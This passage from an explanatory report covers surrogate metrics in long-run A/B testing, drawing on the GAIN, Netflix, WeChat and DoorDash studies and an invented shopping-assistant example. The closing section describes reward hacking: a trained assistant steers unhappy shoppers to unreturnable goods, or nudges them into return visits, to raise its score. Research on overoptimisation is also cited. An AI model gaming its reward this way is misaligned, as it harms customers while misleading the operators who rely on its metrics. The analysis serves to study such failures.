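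Both the surrogacy and comparability assumptions fail here, but the surrogacy failure causes most of the error. Comparability fails because buyers in the experiment place 1.72 repeat orders on average, rather than 2.0. If the company used 1.72 for every buyer, it would still expect B to gain 0.024 orders per shopper, which corrects only 0.006 of the total error of 0.050. The other 0.044 comes from the surrogacy failure, treating A's buyers and B's buyers as alike, so more recent historical data would barely have helped. Athey and colleagues derive general formulas for both errors and show that a failure of comparability causes little error when the change barely affects the early measures. Here the change raised purchases only from 8% to 10%.

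Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this kind of result the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved the drug on that basis, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

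In 2013 the statistician Tyler VanderWeele worked out conditions that rule out the paradox, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) summarises them. In shopping terms, the new assistant must not reduce purchases, buyers must come back at least as often as non-buyers, and the new assistant must not reduce repeat orders among either buyers or non-buyers. B meets the first two conditions but not the third, because repeat orders among buyers fall from 2.0 to 1.5. The conditions concern averages, so an assistant that met all three could still harm some customers.

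VanderWeele also proposed three questions for judging the danger in advance, listed in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, and a pushy assistant gives reason to worry about each:

- Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? B might sell people things that don't suit them.
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Keen customers buy more and also come back more.
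- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters? B's extra buyers might be people whom no purchase would turn into regular customers.

### Adding returns to the index

The company can fix the index by including whether the buyer kept the item. Then h is 2.1 for someone who kept it, 0.1 for someone who returned it and 0.5 for a non-buyer, and the predictions match the truth. Compared with A, B has 6 fewer kept purchases and 26 more returns per 1,000 shoppers. A kept purchase predicts 1.6 more repeat orders than no purchase, and a return predicts 0.4 fewer, so the predicted effect is −6 × 1.6 − 26 × 0.4 = −20 orders per 1,000 shoppers.

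To use this index, the company has to wait for the returns. If they arrive evenly over 30 days, as in the earlier example, an index built after two weeks still favours B.

| Measures in the index | A | B | Predicted effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 0.620 | 0.650 | +0.030 |
| Purchase and returns in the first 14 days | 0.620 | 0.627 | +0.007 |
| Purchase and returns in all 30 days | 0.620 | 0.600 | −0.020 |
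| Actual repeat orders | 0.620 | 0.600 | −0.020 |

Past buyers who kept an item for two weeks rarely returned it later, and they placed 2.05 repeat orders on average. But 16 of the 86 customers who still have an item from B after two weeks are about to return it. The index would not favour A until day 19.

The repaired index also assumes that people who keep their purchases place the same number of repeat orders, on average, under A and B. Suppose, as in an earlier variation on this example, that only half of the unhappy buyers return their purchases, and that unhappy buyers place just 0.1 repeat orders whether or not they do. Then 30 of B's 70 kept purchases belong to unhappy people, compared with 4 of A's 76. If past buyers were like A's, h for a kept purchase is still 2.1, and the company still expects B to lose 0.020 orders per shopper. The actual loss would be 0.076, nearly four times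 as much. Adding a survey answer or a second-week visit to the index might reduce that error.

Athey and colleagues use a similar example to argue for including several measures. In data on informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy. An index based only on clicks would therefore predict more sales from a clickbait ad, which attracts clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Including the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

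However, adding more measures to the index does not change the outcome it predicts. If that outcome is repeat orders, a high prediction does not necessarily mean shoppers will be better off, because they can keep ordering from a shop that overcharges them.

### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a job-training programme that California ran in the 1980s to help people on welfare find work. Its long-run effects were already known because the research organisation MDRC had evaluated it in a randomised trial, and researchers had later followed the participants for nine years (36 quarters).

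Athey and colleagues treated the Riverside County trial as the new experiment. It had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. They set aside Riverside's long-run results and used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the historical sample, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. The early measures were each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments.

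Over the nine years, the Riverside programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The table shows what researchers would have estimated if they had stopped earlier. The simple estimate is the effect on employment so far, which is an autosurrogate, or short-run version of the long-run metric.

| Quarters of data | Simple estimate | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
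|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then shrank, so the simple estimate was far too high for years. The index did better because it accounted for how long early jobs had lasted in the other three places. The results for earnings were similar. The true effect was $249 a quarter. With six quarters of data, the index gave $239 and the simple estimate was $327.

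The index was also more precise than the nine-year result. With six quarters of data, its standard error in the table is half that of the full experiment, though the paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction. An index can be more precise because it replaces each person's later history, which depends a good deal on luck, with the average for people who had a similar start.

That precision can mislead, because standard errors measure chance variation and leave out the risk that an assumption is wrong. With one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which would have seemed to rule out the true effect of 6.4 points. Only the long-run data showed that one quarter was too little and six were enough. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a shared library of indices that have matched long-run results, so that others studying similar programmes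 can know which measures to use and how long to wait.

They had the long-run results, so they could also test the assumptions. If surrogacy holds, being in the programme should not help predict a person's long-run employment once the early measures are known. With one quarter of measures, being in the programme still made a difference of 5.2 points, but with six quarters the difference was 0.4 points and could easily have been chance.

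Comparability did not hold even with six quarters of early data. People in Riverside had long-run employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record and traits, a gap too large to be due to chance. The estimate was still close, perhaps because a gap that affects everyone equally cancels out when the control group's average is subtracted from the programme group's.

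Athey and colleagues also used the six quarters of data to calculate the range of possible long-run effects under weaker assumptions. The range was −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy, and −7.6 to +19.4 without comparability. Both ranges include zero, so dropping either assumption left it unclear whether the programme helped. The index's accuracy therefore depended heavily on assumptions that a company would normally be unable to test.

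### When the change stays in place

Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change violates the usual surrogacy assumption. A company that launches a new assistant keeps using it, so B would also advise returning customers on their second and third orders. The first month's measures can't capture that later advice. By contrast, a job-training programme ends, and the index predicts what happens to people afterwards.

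In the example, past buyers who kept an item placed 2.1 repeat orders when the old assistant advised them. If B stays in place, its customers might tire of the pressure and place only 1.8. B's true average would then be 0.070 × 1.8 + 0.030 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.579, so B would lose 0.041 orders per shopper, about twice the loss that the repaired index predicts. The index could also predict too few orders for B. If B talked its remaining customers into 2.5 repeat orders each, its average would be 0.628, higher than A's, and repeat orders would no longer be a good sign of satisfaction.

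Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, developed a method for changes that stay in place. It uses the experiment's own data to estimate how customers change from one period to the next under the new version and under the old one, then projects both patterns forward.

Suppose customers visit a shop once a week on average, and a two-week test finds these patterns:

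Under A: next week's visits = 0.25 + 0.75 × this week's visits

Under B: next week's visits = 0.20 + 0.75 × this week's visits

A's customers stay at one visit a week. B's average falls to 0.95 in the first week and 0.91 in the second. A company that carried forward the average effect from the test would expect a lasting fall of about 7%. Applying B's pattern repeatedly gives an average of 0.81 visits in the twelfth week, a fall of 19%.

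The full method uses several measures at once and uses each week's predictions to predict the next week's measures. It relies on modified forms of the two assumptions. First, the new version's past effects must influence the future only through the current measures. Second, the relationships between one period's measures and the next's must stay the same after the test ends, though the measures themselves can rise or fall.

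Huang and colleagues tried the method on two long experiments in the search function of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The outcome was the number of days a week a person searched. The first experiment ran for seven weeks with about 1.3 million people, and the treatment group got shortcuts to small apps they had recently used. The effect rose sharply for two weeks and then levelled off. The second ran for 20 weeks with 3.6 million people, and the treatment group saw a panel of trending topics. The effect showed no clear decline for seven weeks but fell steadily after the eighth, and WeChat decided against launching the panel.

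The table compares the new method with assuming that the average effect so far will continue. Bias is the average error in one direction. Mean squared error also includes how widely the estimates vary.

| Experiment and data used | Bias, new method | Bias, carrying forward | Squared error, new method | Squared error, carrying forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App shortcuts, 2 weeks | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
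| App shortcuts, 3 weeks | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| App shortcuts, 4 weeks | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Trending topics, 8 weeks | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
| Trending topics, 9 weeks | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Trending topics, 10 weeks | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

The new method had less bias in every comparison, and it captured the direction each effect was heading. From two weeks of data on the app shortcuts, it predicted an effect of 1.347 in the seventh week, and the true figure was 1.278. But it had the larger squared error in five of the six comparisons, because an error in one week's prediction carries over into the next. Huang and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off for less bias. A company deciding whether to launch a change might agree if it mainly wanted to know whether an early gain would last, but it should not put much weight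 on the exact number.

WeChat Search ran only these two long experiments on a single change in the period, and neither involved purchases. The long-run effects of an assistant that gives shopping advice would probably be harder to predict. If parcels take three weeks to arrive, and customers start to distrust B only when their first one is disappointing, a two-week test won't capture that distrust. Projecting its patterns forward would predict continued success.

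### When past customers received other treatments

Historical data can also mislead if the company was already trying to win repeat business. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) studies firms that offer customers repeated incentives such as discounts. A customer who responds well to one discount often gets another. The later discounts raise long-run revenue, but a standard index treats that revenue as a result of the customer's early behaviour.

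For example, suppose a software firm gives some customers a coupon that adds 10 hours of use in the month it arrives. Half of any extra use carries over to the next month, and each hour brings in $1. One coupon earns $10 in the first month and $5 in the second, or $15 in total. But in the past, each extra hour of use in the first month also raised a customer's chance of getting a second coupon by 4 percentage points. A second coupon earns $10 in the second month, so each extra hour appears to bring in another 40 cents. The historical data therefore link an hour of early use to $1.90 of revenue instead of $1.50, and the index values a new coupon at $19 instead of $15.

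Battocchi and colleagues remove the effect of later treatments before they build the index. In this example, the firm would compare customers who had the same use in the first month and find that a second coupon adds $10 to second-month revenue. It would subtract $10 from the revenue of every past customer who got a second coupon, then fit the index to the adjusted revenue. An hour of early use would then be worth $1.50 and the first coupon $15. With more than two periods, the method works backwards and removes the effect of each later treatment in turn.

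The adjusted index can also estimate the value of a kind of incentive the firm has never used, which the paper calls a novel treatment. The new incentive can affect the early measures differently from past incentives, as long as the relationship between those measures and later revenue stays the same.

Battocchi and colleagues tested this on artificial data modelled on a large corporation's records of customer incentives. Across 100 simulated data sets for each setting, the ordinary index consistently overestimated the effects. The adjusted index was about as accurate as an estimate made from the real long-run outcomes, and it did equally well with a new treatment. The test was favourable to the method because the simulation used linear relationships like those the method assumes.

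Whether a shop should make this adjustment depends on what it wants to know. Suppose it emails a discount code to everyone who keeps a purchase, and the codes account for some of the 2.1 repeat orders. If the shop plans to continue the emails, the unadjusted figure better forecasts how many orders will follow a kept purchase. To estimate how many of those orders the assistant's advice would lead to without the codes, the shop needs the adjusted figure.

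## How accurate are surrogates when checked against real long-run results?

Researchers can check a surrogate with any experiment that ran long enough to show the real effect. They hide the later data, predict the effect from the early data and compare the prediction with the real effect. Athey and colleagues did this with one job-training programme, and Netflix has done it with 200 experiments.

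### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used tests that compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with control groups. The outcome was a daily measure, which the paper doesn't name, averaged over the 63 days after a member entered the test. They predicted that average from the first 14 days of the same measure, so their index was an autosurrogate, with a separate weight for each day.

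The predictions were right on average. Zhang and colleagues then classified every result as significantly positive, significantly negative or neither, and the 14-day index and the 63-day measurement led to the same classification about 95% of the time.

The results for launch decisions are less impressive. Suppose Netflix launches every version with a significantly positive result. Then 79% of the versions it would launch based on the index also had a significantly positive 63-day result (the precision), and it would launch 65% of all the versions with such a 63-day result (the recall).

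Agreement can be high despite these lower figures because most tests find no significant effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions have a significantly positive result after two months. With Netflix's precision and recall, launch decisions based on the index would include 65 of those versions and 17 others. The 35 missed successes and 17 mistaken launches make 52 wrong decisions, or 95% agreement, compared with 90% for launching nothing.

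At Netflix, about 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. By the index, 86.5% of results were not significant. If both percentages are right, the index and the two-month results disagreed at least 7.5% of the time, so the real agreement was probably slightly below 95%.

The index never recommended a version that was significantly harmful after two months. Zhang and colleagues argue that speed makes up for the missed successes. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many good changes, but cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many experiments. Their argument assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the current ones and cost little to test.

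However, the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average that the index predicts. Suppose a change raises viewing by 3 minutes a day for two weeks, then leaves it half a minute a day below its original level for the other seven. The 63-day average still rises by about 0.3 minutes a day, so the change would pass under both methods despite having reduced viewing for seven weeks. The study shows that two weeks of data can often stand in for a two-month average, but it provides little evidence about what happens at the end of the two months or later.

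### Nine trials that lasted for years

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested surrogate indices over much longer periods, using nine randomised trials in developing countries with results from 5 to 20 years after treatment. The programmes included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. For each trial, they estimated the long-run effect directly, then removed the long-run outcomes and estimated it again with an index.

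On average, the index underestimated positive long-run effects by 0.05 standard deviations. The error was in the same direction with every prediction method tested, from a regression on one early measure to machine learning. The paper suggests this happened because the index left out some of the early outcomes through which the programmes worked, and because the prediction model was itself biased. The bias may have been smaller for simpler programmes. The evidence on whether it grows over longer periods was inconclusive.

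The standard errors averaged 52% of those in the full trials. A trial would need almost four times as many people to gain that much precision.

This trade is better in smaller trials. If the index were always 0.05 too low, its total error (squared bias plus squared standard error) would be smaller than the full trial's only with fewer than about 600 people in each group. An online platform with a million users in each group has little sampling error to remove, so a small bias matters more.

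Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That would be unsafe for a pushy shopping assistant, because an index based on purchases can overstate the true effect, as in the previous section's example.

They also found no sign that the bias depended on how well the model predicted long-run outcomes in the historical data. A model can accurately predict which people will do well and still misestimate a programme's effect on them.

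### Why ordinary customer data mislead

Loyal customers buy more early on and come back anyway, a problem that statisticians call confounding. To see how far it can mislead an index, suppose a shop has 500 regular customers and 500 occasional ones:

| | Buy in the first month | Orders each over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 regular customers | 400 | 4 |
| 500 occasional customers | 100 | 1 |

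In this shop, an early purchase has no effect on later orders. But most early buyers are regulars, so early buyers later place an average of 3.4 orders and non-buyers 1.6. An index fitted to these records would predict 1.8 additional later orders for each early purchase. If a new assistant persuaded 50 more people to buy early, the company would expect 90 extra later orders and get none.

The shop could reduce this problem by comparing regulars only with regulars. Google researchers did something similar in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. They compared people who had started out visiting equally often and looked for behaviour that predicted more frequent visits over five months. But people who visit equally often may still differ in ways the company can't see.

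More elaborate adjustments don't reliably solve the problem. Researchers compared the true effect measured in Pandora's long experiment on radio ads with estimates from ordinary listening records. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a wide range of statistical methods often gave biased answers, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

A biased index can still lead to good decisions. For example, an index that doubles every effect ranks the changes correctly. Two organisations at the 2026 workshop said effects on their indices were highly correlated with the real long-run effects. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used predicted outcomes to decide which customers to target in churn-prevention experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that this worked about as well as targeting on the real long-run outcomes, but that the comparison had little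 power to detect a difference.

### Learning from past experiments, and the noise they share

The workshop participants preferred to learn surrogates from experiments where possible. To do this, a company plots the long-run effect of each past experiment against its short-run effect and fits a line. Random assignment puts about the same share of regular customers in both groups of an experiment, so differences between regular and occasional customers should no longer distort the result.

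But the shares of regulars in the two groups are only about the same. Suppose the shop runs a test with 1,000 people in each group and, by chance, one has 520 regulars and the other has 480. Even if both groups use the same assistant, the group with more regulars should make about 24 more early purchases and place about 120 more orders over the next year. The short-run and long-run estimates are wrong in the same direction because they come from the same people.

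A company can see this problem by creating placebo experiments, in which it takes real test data and randomly reshuffles the labels that show who got which version. The shuffled groups differ only by chance, so every true effect is zero. Yet placebo tests with larger short-run differences still tend to have larger long-run differences. In the invented shop, a line fitted through many such tests would have a slope of 1.8 later orders per early purchase, the same false figure as in the ordinary records.

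Real experiments mix true effects with this noise. The slope of the fitted line is roughly:

slope = (true covariance + noise covariance) / (true variance + noise variance)

Variance measures how much the short-run effects differ between experiments, and covariance measures how much the short-run and long-run effects move together. Both noise terms shrink as each experiment grows. Running more experiments of the same size does not shrink them, so the company would only get a more precise estimate of the wrong slope.

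Suppose the shop's past changes won purchases by putting pressure on people, so that each extra early purchase came with one fewer later order. The true slope is then −1. If the true effects on the purchase rate typically vary by one percentage point between experiments, the company would see this:

| Shoppers in each experiment | Apparent change in later orders per extra purchase |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.5 |
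| 10,000 | +0.4 |
| 100,000 | −0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.0 |

With 10,000 shoppers in each test, the company would conclude that pressure brings customers back. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about clickbait. People who click more may also buy more, but making a page more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

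Netflix's tests are far larger, but their true effects are also far smaller, so the problem remains. Bibaut and colleagues randomly sampled users from each of 96 comparisons in Netflix experiments. With one million users per experiment, the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million.

Shared noise can also make a surrogate look more accurate than it is. In Netflix's 200-test study, the 14-day prediction and the 63-day result came from the same members. If one group happened to include more heavy viewers, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction and would count as agreeing. Some of the 95% agreement could therefore come from shared noise.

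### Removing the shared noise

Bibaut and colleagues describe three ways to correct the slope. The simplest is to subtract the noise. A large platform can estimate very precisely how its metrics vary together among its users, and so calculate how much variance and covariance chance adds to an experiment of a given size. In the invented shop with 10,000 shoppers per test, the observed covariance is 0.00008 and the observed variance is 0.0002. Chance adds 0.00018 to the covariance and 0.0001 to the variance. Subtracting these amounts leaves a covariance of −0.0001 and a variance of 0.0001, which gives the correct slope of −1.

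At Netflix, this correction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%. Bibaut and colleagues did not know the true covariance, so they compared their results with the corrected estimate from the full-sized experiments. This test shows that the method gives more consistent answers across sample sizes, but the test could not detect an error that affects samples of every size.

Subtraction assumes the noise follows the same pattern in every experiment. The jackknife avoids this assumption. For each user, the company calculates the experiment's effect without that user and multiplies it by the user's own result. Since no user's noise is multiplied by itself, only the shared effect of the treatment remains on average. However, this method requires every user's data and can be very slow.

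The remaining method, limited information maximum likelihood, rescales the data so that noise is equally large in every direction, then finds the line closest to the points. In simulations, it was more precise than subtraction when the treatment worked entirely through the short-run metrics. When the treatment also affected the outcome directly, the method could be badly wrong, while subtraction still recovered the right slope.

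Subtraction works in that case only if a change's direct effect on the outcome is unrelated to its effect on the short-run metrics. A pushy assistant would break this condition because the pressure that wins extra purchases also drives people away. The invented shop's slope of −1 describes what happens when pressure raises purchases, so it would give the wrong prediction for a new assistant that raised purchases by giving people better information.

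Companies can also use experiment splitting, which means randomly dividing each experiment's users into two halves and comparing the short-run effect in one half with the long-run effect in the other. The treatment is the same in both halves, but a chance surplus of regulars in one half doesn't affect the other. In the invented shop, this would give the slope the right sign, but noise in the short-run estimates would still make it too shallow, at about −0.3 with 10,000 shoppers. The company can correct this by replacing the variance in the formula with the covariance between the two halves' short-run effects.

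Meta also learns its surrogates from experiments. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Day, Dalton and colleagues, in which the company uses past experiments as instruments to predict long-term changes. An instrument shifts the short-run metric but is unrelated to what kind of person the user is, and random assignment fits that description. Meta also regularises its model, limiting the weights so that chance patterns in the data have less influence.

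### The best proxy depends on the size of the test

A company that has removed the noise from its past results still has to choose a metric for its next test, which will have noise of its own. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, measure a proxy's quality by how closely its estimated effect tracks the true long-run effect:

quality = correlation of the true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

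For example, a shop might choose between orders and kept purchases as its metric. Kept purchases predict repeat business better but are noisier. Suppose the true effects on repeat business have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects on orders and 0.9 with those on kept purchases. Suppose also that, in a test with 100,000 shoppers, the noise variance is half the variance of true effects for orders and eight times the variance of true effects for kept purchases.

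| Shoppers in the test | Quality of orders | Quality of kept purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The shop should use orders as the metric for the small test and kept purchases for the large one. This is sound advice for a single decision, but a shop that only ran small tests would keep choosing orders, which count good and bad sales alike.

Tripuraneni and colleagues combined several proxies into one, with weights that change with the size of the test. They first had to use a statistical model to separate true effects from noise in past experiments, because the noise in many of their proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-run outcome.

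The combined proxy was evaluated on 307 tests of a Google recommendation system, and was always scored on tests that had not been used to set its weights. The score was how often the proxy and the long-run outcome were both significant in the same direction, minus how often they were significant in opposite directions. The combined proxy scored 0.67, while an earlier method for combining the proxies and the best single metric both scored 0.61. That single metric gave a significant result in only 6% of tests, compared with 18% for the combined proxy.

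The combined proxy had a quality of only 0.30, the highest of any proxy compared. If effects follow the bell curve that the method assumes, this proxy gets the direction of the true long-run effect right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That figure includes many tests whose true effects are close to zero, where a mistake matters little. Still, even the best available proxy may be weak evidence about any one change.

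In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) recommends that companies use a weighted average of the proxy and the target outcome when they can observe the target, but only with a lot of noise. In 15 Netflix tests covering 50 versions, the proxy, which he calls clicks, was about six times as sensitive as the target, a later step he calls plays.

| Users per version | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
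|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (the median) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | About 10% | About 90% |

Chou's simulations also show that when tests relied on the proxy alone, larger ones were more likely to lead to approval of changes that had no effect on the target. This is because a change can affect clicks without affecting plays, and a larger test is better at detecting the effect on clicks. A shop that judged its assistant only by orders would have the same problem. With enough data, it would become nearly certain that the pushy assistant sells more, but it would learn nothing about whether customers keep what they buy.

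Chou split the experiments to check for shared noise and found it had little effect on these results. But Netflix observed clicks and plays in the same tests, so his study is about choosing between a precise metric and a noisy one. It doesn't test a forecast of what users do months later.

### Matching a new test to similar old ones

In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, and their results cast doubt on the assumptions behind the usual surrogate index. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear, early treatment effects should predict later effects in the same way that early outcomes predict later outcomes. In the DoorDash data, the two relationships differed by more than chance would plausibly explain (p = 0.000023).

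Hartog and colleagues therefore predict the effect itself. Their method finds past experiments whose daily effects followed a similar path to the new test's from days 6 to 19, and uses them to predict the new test's effect on day 55. If an effect has been fading for two weeks, the forecast relies mainly on past effects that also faded early. The method needs only each experiment's daily averages, which are much easier to store and analyse than individual users' records.

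Hartog and colleagues tested the new method on DoorDash's experiments in the order the company had run them. Each time, they built it from the first 50 to 140 experiments and predicted the results of the next 50, as a company would have to do in practice. It made smaller errors than two methods that predict the outcome for each group in an experiment and then take the difference. They used those two methods in place of the surrogate index, which they could not run because they lacked individual users' data, so the study doesn't show how much better the new method is than the index.

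Their theory also assumes that each experiment is large enough for noise among individual users to be negligible. If the experiments are too small, the method learns from the shared noise that Bibaut and colleagues warn about. The test might not reveal this, because the early and late effects in each new experiment are also measured on the same users.

### What the workshop recommends

The workshop participants agreed that a company must run some long experiments to validate a surrogate. A few are enough for that, but learning a surrogate purely from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as there are metrics in the index, and usually many more. Most companies don't have enough relevant experiments to do this.

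The experiments also have to resemble the changes the company wants to judge. Participants thought an index learned from notification changes could be very misleading about ranking changes, and an old index may not suit a company's current work. Teams tend to stop clearly harmful tests early, so the remaining long experiments provide more evidence about modest improvements than about serious mistakes. An index could pass every available check and still fail on an assistant that had learned to pressure its users.

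Workshop participants also favoured simple surrogates. They found that the short-run version of the long-run metric was often hard to beat, at least at predicting which changes a company would launch. Managers want to know why a surrogate moved, and they lose trust in one that nobody can explain. But participants listed exceptions, including rare purchases, radical changes to a product, and platforms where revenue and engagement move in different directions, all of which could apply to a new shopping assistant.

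### Which outcomes these checks cover

Most of these checks concern whether people keep using a service. The Google study of long-term user experience predicted visits, and Huang and colleagues predicted how often people searched in WeChat. Netflix's 200-test study and the 307-test Google study don't name their long-run outcomes. Google's experts chose the three proxies in the 307-test study because they thought them relevant to long-term user satisfaction, but the paper doesn't report comparing them with what users said about their satisfaction. The development trials measured how programmes affected people years later, but didn't involve buying advice.

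None of these studies reports a check against product returns, purchase regret or surveyed welfare. The StubHub experiment suggests that repeat purchase rates can fail to reflect losses to buyers.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2026), some of them at Airbnb, give a hypothetical example of the kind of failure a shop would most want to detect. A search ranking favours cheap, low-quality products, so sales jump, but repeat purchases later fall as customers lose trust. To test whether a surrogate would detect such a change, a company would need past experiments in which some versions sold people worse products, and records of how those purchases turned out.

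A shop could check how well a surrogate predicts returns without waiting years, because most return windows close within weeks. It could use the first two weeks of data from each past test to predict how many purchases buyers would keep after 60 days, then compare the predictions with its records. Regret would be harder to check, because the shop would have to survey buyers in each test before it knew which tests it would need.

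## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the surrogate?

A surrogate that is good enough for choosing between versions can still be a bad training reward. Netflix, Google and DoorDash checked their surrogates on changes that engineers had already built for their own reasons, and the companies needed the surrogates only to decide which changes to keep. When a developer uses a surrogate as a training reward, it scores millions of answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common.

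Even if a surrogate is accurate for almost every answer, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a large set can favour its rare errors. Suppose that one possible answer in 1,000 contains a trick that raises the surrogate score without helping the shopper, and that these answers outscore all the others. A company that checks answers at random will find the surrogate accurate 99.9% of the time. If it generates two answers and keeps the higher-scoring one, it has a 0.2% chance of keeping a trick. If it uses the same surrogate to choose from 1,000 answers, the chance rises to 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain to keep a trick.

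Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including methods that no assistant had used when the company gathered its historical data. The surrogacy and comparability assumptions are therefore most likely to fail for the answers with the highest scores.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how a company improved its chat models through successive updates, A/B testing each one and treating engagement as the main sign of success. Each test compares two finished versions, but a team that repeatedly keeps the winner is also optimising for engagement, only more slowly than a training algorithm would.

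### Assistant C

The invented shop fixed its index by including returns. The index now predicts 2.1 repeat orders for a shopper who keeps a purchase, 0.1 for one who returns it and 0.5 for one who buys nothing. With these values, it correctly ranks the plain assistant, A, above the pushy assistant, B.

Suppose the shop now uses the index as a reward, and training produces assistant C. Like B, C sells to 100 of 1,000 shoppers and leaves 30 of them dissatisfied. But C steers people towards goods that are hard to return, such as engraved gifts, final-sale items and bulky furniture. Only 5 of the 30 send their purchase back. The index counts the other 25 as satisfied:

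Index: 0.095 × 2.1 + 0.005 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.65

If dissatisfied customers place only 0.1 repeat orders whether or not they return the item, the true figure is:

Truth: 0.070 × 2.1 + 0.030 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.60

| Assistant | Buyers | Dissatisfied | Returns | Repeat orders per shopper, by the index | Actual repeat orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
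| C | 100 | 30 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

C has the highest score of the three, but it brings the shop no more repeat business than B and is worse for customers. It leaves 25 people stuck with something they don't want, while B's unhappy customers got refunds. A shop that had compared only A with B would have had no reason to doubt its index.

A model can learn to prevent returns without anyone intending it. When a customer is dissatisfied, the reward is 0.1 if the item comes back and 2.1 if it doesn't, so preventing a return adds 2.0 to the reward. Turning a non-buyer into a satisfied customer adds only 1.6. If some of the model's early answers happen to recommend engraved gifts, fewer returns follow, and training makes such answers more common.

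In the historical data, customers who kept a purchase were nearly always satisfied, because no assistant had been steering shoppers to unsuitable goods they couldn't return. C does this, so a kept purchase no longer reliably indicates satisfaction.

### Notifications every seven days

One participant in the 2026 workshop called this kind of failure "metric gaming". In the example Sigerson and colleagues relay, a company finds from past experiments that seven-day engagement correlates with 60-day engagement. It then tries to raise seven-day engagement by sending people a notification every seven days.

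To see why this fails, suppose that 300 of 1,000 users return unprompted on day seven, and 60% of them are still active on day 60, compared with 20% of the rest. That makes 320 long-run users. A notification then brings back another 200 of the 1,000 on day seven. The company's model applies the 60% rate to them too and predicts 400 long-run users. If those 200 only tap the notification and leave, and are no more likely to be active on day 60 than before, there will still be 320.

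A shopping assistant could do the same without sending any notifications. If part of its reward depended on the user returning in the second week, it might learn to end its answers by offering to check the price again in eight days.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Researchers call this problem overoptimisation when the surrogate is a learned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's scores in place of human judgements. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models. As they optimised harder, the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the smaller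 model's score kept rising.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the drift from the starting model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in AdLlama's training), the true gain follows these curves:

best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

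reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α reflects how much optimising helps at first, and β how quickly the errors build up. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero when *d* is 4. A developer who stopped checking at *d* = 1 would have seen a gain of 0.75 that was still rising.

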